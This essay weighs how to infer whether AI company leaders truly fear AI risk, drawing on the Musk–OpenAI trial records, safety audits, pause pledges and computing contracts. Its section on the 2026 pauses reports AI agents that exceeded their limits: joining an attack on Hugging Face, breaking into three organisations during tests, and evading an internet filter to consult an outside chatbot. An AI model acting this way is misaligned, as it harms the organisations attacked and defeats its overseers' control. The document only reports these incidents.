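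In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that ExxonMobil had paid for the review to help defend itself against lawsuits. They also cited a 1983 report in which Mobil's staff discussed estimates that doubled carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. This largely answers the point about separate companies, since Mobil had been told about the danger long before it advertised its doubts.

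To answer the charge that the sample was selective, Supran and Oreskes searched the newspaper's archive and examined 1,448 advertorials, of which 61 took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused. For 1989–2004, the share expressing doubt was 72%, compared with 81% in Greenpeace's collection. It was 51% when they included earlier and later years. They say the larger sample reinforced their conclusion. It confirmed that most advertorials in the original period expressed doubt, but it also showed that doubt was somewhat overrepresented in Greenpeace's collection.

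A similar study of AI developers would lack an outside standard like the UN panel's reports, so it would work better for facts that appear in both internal and public documents, such as a model's test results. It would also leave open whose beliefs the internal documents expressed, which is a problem with any claim about what a group believes. For example, Exxon's management committee heard a scientist's warming projections in 1978, but this doesn't show that its members believed them.

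### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

The largest collection of internal records from an AI developer comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Many of the founders' messages became public through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. OpenAI had also published some of them to defend itself.

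When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, it said publicly that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk wrote back to agree.

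The launch announcement accurately described what OpenAI was doing, but readers could easily have taken openness for a lasting principle. At least two founders considered it temporary, and one of them valued it partly as a way to attract researchers. OpenAI told the public in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

Sutskever's email is evidence that OpenAI tailored its message about openness, but it also suggests that Sutskever, one of its founders, privately worried about the danger of AI. He was responding to an essay which argued that open research could help a reckless group build an unsafe system, and he accepted the argument.

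The founders also chose the funding figure they announced for its effect. According to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial, Brockman testified that Musk had emailed before the launch to say that $100 million was too little to announce and that the figure should be $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". Musk offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, so the $1 billion had some basis, but OpenAI later said the nonprofit received far less.

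Altman's 2015 emails to Musk are some evidence against the suspicion that he exaggerated his fear of AI that year. In May he wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded that the answer was almost certainly no, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The emails are consistent with the essay he published that February. But Musk was already famous for warning about AI, and Altman wanted his money and support, so he might have written the same thing even if he were insincere. A message from Altman to a friend who didn't care about AI risk would be better evidence.

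The founders' later emails support one claim that both sides made in public, that no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and objected that the proposed company structure could give Musk absolute control. He also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motive. Sutskever risked losing OpenAI's largest donor by writing this, so the email is stronger evidence of what he believed than praise for OpenAI's mission would have been.

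### Brockman's journal

By the summer of 2017 the founders had realised they needed much more computing power and were discussing how a company might raise the money for it. Brockman kept a private journal during these months. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes a 2017 entry: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" KTVU dates what seems to be the same entry to August and words it slightly differently. By the time of the trial his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion.

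The talks with Musk failed in September. Musk told the others to leave or to continue as a nonprofit, and his lawyer said at trial that Brockman had indicated he would stay. Altman wrote to Musk that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". In October Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison, told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and agree not to quit for a time. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that they considered these terms but never agreed. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

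The most disputed passages come from notes Brockman made on 6 November 2017. Musk's lawyers quoted short extracts in a court filing, and OpenAI then published longer ones. "B-corp" here means a for-profit company with a public purpose.

| Subject | What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer text adds |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' preference | Brockman and Sutskever had concluded that they really wanted a B-corp | Sutskever had said that his preference wasn't fixed and that he could be happy with a nonprofit |
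| What to tell Musk | They couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a B-corp three months later it would have been a lie | They should say that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise |
| What Musk would say | He would be right that they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit company | They wanted that company without him, and the "true answer" was that they wanted him out |
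| Converting without Musk | Taking the nonprofit from him would be wrong and morally bankrupt | Brockman realised this after a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone as well as it could |

Musk's lawyers read these passages as proof of a secret plan that Brockman knew was dishonest. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal when she refused to dismiss the case, writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, not whether he had deceived anyone. OpenAI replied that Brockman and Sutskever had refused to make a promise because they might later break it.

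The longer text supports OpenAI's reading of the passage about what to tell Musk. Brockman was looking for a statement that would be true. He wrote that the nonprofit commitment would turn out to have been a lie if they made it and then formed a B-corp, so The Next Web is wrong to say that he called the commitment "a lie".

However, the added words help OpenAI less with the admission about honesty. They narrow what the founders were hiding from a wish for a for-profit company to a wish for one without Musk, but Brockman still wrote that Musk's complaint would be correct. The careful statement he had drafted wouldn't have told Musk that they wanted him gone. Brockman seems to have wanted to avoid making a false promise while keeping from Musk something that plainly mattered to him. OpenAI's version also omits text directly after this admission, so readers still can't see the full passage.

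OpenAI has a much stronger complaint about how Musk's lawyers quoted the notes of a September 2017 call. They quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. In the full sentence, he was asking how to change it from a nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a B-corp or an ordinary company, which is nearly the opposite. In the same call, Sutskever suggested that the mission could be to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". This shows that the founders talked about catastrophe when planning the company, as well as in public.

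Altman's position also looks weaker in the private notes than in his email to Musk. On 6 November he told the others that his views were weakly held, and that if they wouldn't be happy with the nonprofit they should work out how to form a B-corp. His enthusiasm in September could still have been real, since he could have liked the nonprofit without insisting on it. But Musk testified that he kept giving money because of such assurances, and he might have acted differently if he had known how easily Altman would give way.

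Brockman's notes include a version of the costly-signal test. According to the notes, Musk wasn't going to risk his own fortune on OpenAI or give up his plans for Mars. If he really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, "then why not?" It is unclear from the notes whether Brockman or Zilis asked this question.

### What the verdict decided

The jury heard three weeks of testimony, deliberated for less than two hours, and found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first and August 2022 for the second. The nine jurors had only an advisory role, but the judge accepted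 their verdict and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury also didn't decide the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Brockman deceived Musk in 2017, or whether any of the founders were sincere about their mission.

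Both sides claimed more than the verdict decided. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk said nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and announced an appeal. An appeal would probably also be about the dates. The judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Fortune reports that this may make the finding hard to overturn.

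The trial did produce some evidence about attitudes to risk. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described the February 2018 staff meeting where Musk announced he was leaving. Achiam said that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast in case someone else misused it, and that Musk called him a "jackass" when he objected that a race would be unsafe. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a trophy for his stand on safety. Achiam was recalling events from eight years earlier, and his stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million. If his account is right, Musk's private fear made him want to go faster, and an observer who expected every worried executive to slow down would have misread him.

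### Sutskever's memo

In October 2025, Musk's lawyers also questioned Sutskever under oath about Altman's brief removal in November 2023. Before the board acted, Sutskever had sent its independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The board then told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. This was milder than the memo's accusation, perhaps because lawyers had considered what Altman could sue over.

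Although the memo was private, Sutskever wrote it to persuade directors to act. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He also testified that most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. Days after the removal, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in it. At the trial, Altman denied that he had tried to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to KTVU.

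Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new version of GPT-4 didn't need to go before the company's safety board. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he said he hadn't told Altman this. If that account is right, Altman gave a colleague false information about a safety check, although he could have misunderstood the lawyer. According to OpenAI's summary of a later outside review, the board fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety. OpenAI didn't publish the full review.

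If the accusation is true, Altman's statements about AI risk, whether alarming or reassuring, are weaker evidence of what he believes. The memo can't show whether he privately thinks the risk is greater or smaller than he says. Someone who tells colleagues different things may do so to avoid conflict, and could still be sincere about extinction risk.

### AGI defined by profit

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different test in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its early investors.

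The definition mattered because Microsoft's licence didn't cover AGI. OpenAI had presented this exclusion as a way for its nonprofit board to keep control of the most powerful systems. Microsoft had invested billions and needed protection against a board that might declare AGI early to end the licence, and an amount of money is easier to agree on than a comparison with human workers.

The agreement is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of how it thought about intelligence, because people can sign a contract without believing its definitions. A system could become dangerous long before it could earn $100 billion, and under the reported test Microsoft would have kept its rights to that system. Either OpenAI's negotiators didn't expect to need the exclusion that soon, or they valued Microsoft's money more. They may also have relied on other protections. Altman testified that if OpenAI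 had a safety reason not to commercialise some research, Microsoft couldn't commercialise it either.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement with one that required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if OpenAI had reached AGI. The Next Web notes that the companies had also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive by the time of the trial. When an OpenAI executive says that AGI is near or still far away, readers should therefore check which definition the executive is using and whether any money depended on it at the time.

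### How people write when others may read it

People often use a diary to try out thoughts they later reject. In his notes of 6 November, Brockman went from "not feeling so great about all of this" to deciding that a meeting had gone as well as possible. He also mixed his own thoughts with things other people had said, and OpenAI had to use coloured text to show which remarks were Musk's. His question about $1 billion may have reflected a settled aim or momentary curiosity, and one line isn't enough to tell which. A view he repeated over months and acted on would be better evidence.

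Which records a lawsuit makes public depends on what the parties are disputing. Musk's case was about who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it, so his lawyers looked for passages about company structure and money. When Musk testified that the worst outcome would be "that AI kills everyone", the judge told him not to make such statements again. If Brockman's journal contained fears about AI, neither side would have had much reason to publish those entries. The trial record is therefore a poor guide to how often OpenAI's leaders discussed catastrophe.

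People also write differently once they expect a lawsuit or a leak. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. In the US government's case against Google's search business, the court heard that Google had trained employees to avoid certain words, such as those suggesting market dominance, and had for years deleted many internal chats after 24 hours. Exxon's scientists had much less reason to be careful in 1982. Now that Brockman's journal has been shown in court, executives at AI companies will probably put less in writing, so a lack of alarm in their future messages will be weaker evidence that they are unworried than it would have been in 2017.

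The frankest records tend to be the oldest. The founders' emails date from before ChatGPT, when the founders were guessing at what AI might become. The emails are useful evidence of why they started a company, but can't show how dangerous they think current models are.

Most of the public records come from OpenAI, because a co-founder sued it. Leaks have revealed a little about other companies. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He had argued publicly that democracies should keep the lead in AI, and he admitted in the message that taking the money would probably enrich dictators. He disliked this, but wrote that a rule against ever benefiting bad people was difficult "to run a business on". The message suggests that his public concern about authoritarian governments was sincere but that he was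 willing to compromise on it. He also predicted that outsiders would call the decision hypocritical, so he may have written the message partly with a leak in mind.

Lawsuits over harm are more likely than disputes between founders to produce records about safety. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide, for example, have reason to demand the test results and messages from the weeks before OpenAI released a particular model. Those records could show whether staff raised a specific danger, who heard about it and what the company told the public at the time.

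## Comparing statements with spending and conduct

Outsiders can often see what an AI company buys, builds or postpones long before they see its internal records. Families who sue over a chatbot may wait years for those records, and a company that nobody sues may never release any. Critics of AI companies rely on evidence of conduct when they argue that executives who feared extinction would stop building AI. Economists use a similar method, called revealed preference, to infer what people want from what they choose. It grew out of Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s.

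### What an act reveals

A driver who slows down near a school may think a child could run into the road, may want to avoid a fine, or may be stuck behind a bus. Her speed depends on her beliefs, aims and constraints, so an observer has to know or assume her aims and constraints to infer her beliefs.

In an invented example, two companies are deciding whether to build a powerful model that their rivals are already building. One company's leaders think the chance of a catastrophe is 12% if they leave the field to less careful rivals and 10% if they stay and spread better safety methods, so they build it. The other company's leaders think the danger is negligible and expect to earn $20 billion, so they build it too. Building the model is equally likely under both beliefs, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help an observer tell which belief a company's leaders hold. The critics'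 argument works only if the worried leaders think that stopping alone would make the world safer.

Worried and unworried companies would respond differently if every rival offered to stop as well. The worried leaders might think a general halt would cut the danger to 1%, and would accept it, while the unworried ones would refuse because they would lose $20 billion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But they all wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on verifiable terms, and none offered to go first. Even an unworried company can safely make that offer if it expects the conditions not to be met.

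### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have testers attack their models to find flaws, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these commitments.

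Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside the companies whether they had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

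| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, at 92%, but half of them earned those points automatically because they made no such models. They scored 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and the individual scores it reports fit the lower one.

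A company can score low because it did not act or because it did not disclose what it did. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the scoring was also generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

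High scores are also weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. The audit is better evidence of how openly companies document their work. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sales. The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. A company can promise what it already does whether or not its leaders are worried, because the promise requires no change. OpenAI scored highest in a year when many of its staff working on long-term risks left, and it did not receive the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

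### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute covers more kinds of conduct and uses expert judgement. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed all nine on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

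Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers graded preparation for extreme risks from future systems most harshly. The highest grade in that category was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that its customers can build the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some force because one indicator rewards companies for stopping users from training safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once the weights are public. But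 it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey. Alibaba and Z.ai disputed other evidence, the US government's allegations that they have ties to China's military.

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This directly affects the scoring, since companies gain credit if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, if they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and if they answered the institute's own survey. A reader therefore can't use the overall grade to test a company's statements against its conduct, because the grade already includes some of the company's statements.

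The institute concludes that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring messages don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. That is a good reason not to rely on their promises, but executives could break a promise while believing everything they said about the danger. The institute found that Mistral's leaders play down the danger and sometimes dismiss it, so Mistral, which received the lowest grade, may be the company whose conduct best matches its statements.

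### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Some pledges include a number that outsiders could in principle check. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told the magazine that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips and that its share had never come close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after both of its leaders had resigned. Fortune's sources were anonymous and sympathetic to the team, and outsiders could not check how OpenAI allocated its chips.

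OpenAI's promise was loosely worded. It could have meant a fifth of the chips every year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. It also covered only the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's capacity triples every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity is less than 1% of what it has three years later. A company that expected to grow that fast could have waited and kept the promise with a small share of its capacity.

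The pledge was weak evidence of worry when OpenAI made it, since it helped with recruitment and nobody outside could enforce it. The reported refusals are stronger evidence, but of priorities rather than worry. They suggest that whoever allocated the chips in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT's success had made them scarce, preferred to use them for something else. Those managers may have thought superintelligence was safe or many years away, or that the team wasn't ready to use more chips. The team's leaders probably helped write the pledge and may have meant it without having the authority to carry it out.

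### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, and promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't adequate for them. It dropped this promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

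Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while its rivals were racing ahead, and that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The worried company in the example races for the same reason, but a company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue could give that reason too.

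The way Anthropic dropped the pledge is slightly more informative. A company that had never meant to pause could have left the promise in place and interpreted it loosely. Anthropic deleted it and faced criticism, which suggests that people there expected the wording to bind them. But SB 53, California's law against false safety statements, had taken effect the month before. A lawyer would have advised any company to remove a promise it might not keep, whatever its founders believed.

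The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, and one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". When four competitors change the same promise, the cause is more likely to be a shared pressure, such as competition or new law, than four separate changes of mind about the danger.

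### Safety's share of computing power

OpenAI had promised computing power for safety work, and in September 2026 Anthropic published a figure for its own. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July and lists alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the safety work. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

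The prospectus gave no amount for safety spending, but other accounts allow a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety throughout the period, safety spending was about $360 million, or roughly 2% of revenue. This estimate is weak because the 6% share comes from one week, and a single large training run can change the proportions.

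The 6% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by one date. It also doesn't measure how frightened a company is, because some safety research, such as writing threat models or reading transcripts, needs people more than chips, while training a frontier model needs enormous numbers of chips. A frightened company that had decided to stay at the frontier would still use most of its computing power on capability.

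Anthropic's decision to publish the figure is better evidence than the figure itself. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to volunteer such a low number, and could have raised it by counting work that served both purposes as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give outside evaluators access to monitor such measures. Regular publication of the share would let readers see whether it rises after an alarming test result and falls before a product launch.

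OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the weeks of work its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, and that growth sped up after a serious incident in July. Moving researchers to safety takes them away from improving products. But the increase doesn't show how large a share of total research time safety receives, because that also depends on the starting level. A company under public criticism might also move staff even if its leaders had not become more afraid.

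### The pauses of 2026

The July incident began as a test of hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then held back some of their work.

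| Act | Cost | Who could verify it | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | A short delay to new products | OpenAI; outsiders had its announcement | Repairing faulty controls; lawsuits; criticism after the attack |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training exercises for several weeks, August | Part of its training programme | Anthropic; outsiders had its blog post | Repairing faulty tests; liability to the three organisations |
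| OpenAI pauses more widely, September | Possibly large, because it set no end date | OpenAI | Its agents had probed US government websites; official investigations |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sales of a new flagship model | Anyone could see that no release followed; only insiders could see the tests | A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product |

The two August pauses are weak evidence that the companies fear catastrophe. Almost any company would stop and repair a system that had just broken into someone else's computers, since carrying on would look reckless in court. If a worried company would pause after such an incident with probability 0.9 and an unworried one with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a pause raises the probability that the company is worried from 50% to 60%. Neither company seems to have given up much by pausing. OpenAI resumed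 its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training evaded an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with the earlier probing of government websites. If the chatbot incident prompted the pause, stopping so much work would suggest that OpenAI was worried about what such behaviour might lead to, since the incident itself harmed nobody. If the pause was a response to its agents' probing of government websites, OpenAI had obvious legal reasons to stop, especially as a senator had opened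 an inquiry earlier that month.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. This probably did OpenAI more commercial harm than the August pauses, as Anthropic had released a strong model the week before and Google announced one two days later. But the test result would also have been a commercial concern, because businesses don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A graph of OpenAI's training results published later in the autumn includes GPT-6.2 and a further internal model, so the company either kept developing new models or had already trained them.

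Publishing that graph may also have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because it shows how well each model predicts text after its initial training, which developers usually keep secret. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the figures help competitors but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Some evidence supports him, since a METR researcher speaking for himself called OpenAI's recent publications extremely valuable to the public. But the graph also advertised a large improvement over earlier models, which would have pleased customers and investors. thezvi warns that the measure leaves out later stages of training and doesn't allow simple comparisons between companies.

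An observer could learn more from a pause that came before any incident, lasted longer than the repairs required, or continued after the press had lost interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators. If those evaluators can see training schedules, they could at least confirm that a future pause happened and what it delayed.

### Altman's deferral of the share sale

On 11 September Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "an ill-advised moment" "given everything happening with safety". He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest. In the same interview, according to *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (Financial Express, 2026), he called it unacceptable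 to take a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. That remark doesn't show whether he thinks the chance is that high.

The deferral does not appear to be a costly signal, because the record suggests that OpenAI neither badly needed the money nor was about to sell shares. The *New York Times* had reported in June that the company was leaning towards going public in 2027, after SpaceX's shares jumped and then fell sharply and the war with Iran unsettled markets. OpenAI said that month that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would be public in 2027, and that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility. Altman therefore gave a new reason for a delay that the company had apparently already planned.

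Outsiders know that OpenAI didn't sell shares, but not whether it would have done so in a calmer year. The safety explanation could still be partly true, because the summer's events may have turned a preference for waiting into a firm decision. But on these facts, OpenAI would have been almost as likely to wait even if it had not been worried about safety.

Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic's plans for a share sale continued despite Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the company listed in November. This is weak evidence that Amodei was less worried than Altman, because the companies had different constraints. Anthropic's founders held a majority of votes, so they had less reason to fear new shareholders. The company's computing bills were also much larger than its revenue could yet cover.

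### What computing contracts reveal

Anthropic has committed to some of those bills for a decade or more. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by CNA about a confidential draft of the prospectus, lists six partners.

| Partner | Expected spending | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely non-cancelable |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Due by July 2033 regardless of use |
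| Amazon | $110 billion | Due by April 2036 regardless of use |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Runs to 2029; largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Due by May 2033 unless Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Supply of computing capacity |

Anthropic must pay about $414 billion of this almost regardless of what happens. Later totals are higher. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports roughly $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites MarketWatch's figure of $807 billion and cautions that such totals combine fixed debts with spending that may never happen. Anthropic removed its own total from the public filing.

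The contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect demand to grow quickly. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) calculates that $518 billion over a decade is roughly $50 billion a year, while the company's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. If demand stalls, Anthropic will pay for idle machines, so a company that privately expected this would find the contracts ruinous. thezvi calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough for less than three years at that average rate.

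The contracts are weaker evidence of when the founders expect very powerful AI. Heavy spending before 2031 is consistent with Anthropic's prediction to the White House that such systems would arrive by early 2027. But Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and leases some of its chips for five years, which would put much of the spending before 2031 whatever the founders expected.

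Large spending commitments reveal almost nothing about how likely a company thinks extinction is. Suppose a contract costs $100 billion and brings in $130 billion if demand arrives, and nothing if it doesn't. The company should sign if it thinks demand has more than about a 77% chance of arriving. If AI killed everyone before the payments were due, the company would neither pay nor earn anything, so the threshold stays at 77% whether it puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 20%.

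The same reasoning applies to the founders' shares. Mint reports that each of the seven planned to sell about $250 million worth in the offering, a little over 1% of an average founder's stake. Keeping the rest suggests they are confident in the business, although banks usually discourage founders from selling much at a listing. It isn't evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because neither cash nor shares would be worth anything afterward.

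If people survived a disaster, Anthropic would still owe the money. After an attack like the internet takeover Amodei described in September, governments might ban the most powerful models, leaving the company with huge bills and less to sell. Leaders who had expected this would have tried to get more contracts like the one with xAI, but they may have failed because chips were scarce. The Google and Amazon contracts also cover spending from April and May 2026, before the summer that Amodei says changed his mind.

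The contracts also don't contradict his call for a slower pace. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and the company says customers want more than it can supply. If all developers agreed to train new models more slowly, Anthropic could sell the spare capacity. It would find a halt to sales much harder to survive, and increasingly so as the payments grow. The contracts may therefore influence what Anthropic's leaders believe in 2028 more than they reflect what the leaders believed when signing them.

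## Testimony of current and former employees

Employees may have heard why their company signed a contract or paused a training run, while outsiders have to guess. They attend meetings, read internal chat and use models the public doesn't know about. For example, people familiar with OpenAI's tests told Fortune (2024) that staff had only nine days to check the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Employees can also report things nobody writes down, such as whether a founder sounded frightened when talking about extinction.

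Employees' testimony is much better evidence of their own beliefs than of their leaders' beliefs. If a researcher says she thinks AI might kill everyone, the main doubt is whether she is being honest. Her claim that her chief executive thinks so is also limited by what she has heard him say, which he may have tailored to her. An executive who needs worried researchers to stay has a reason to sound worried around them and calm around customers.

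### The exchange at Anthropic

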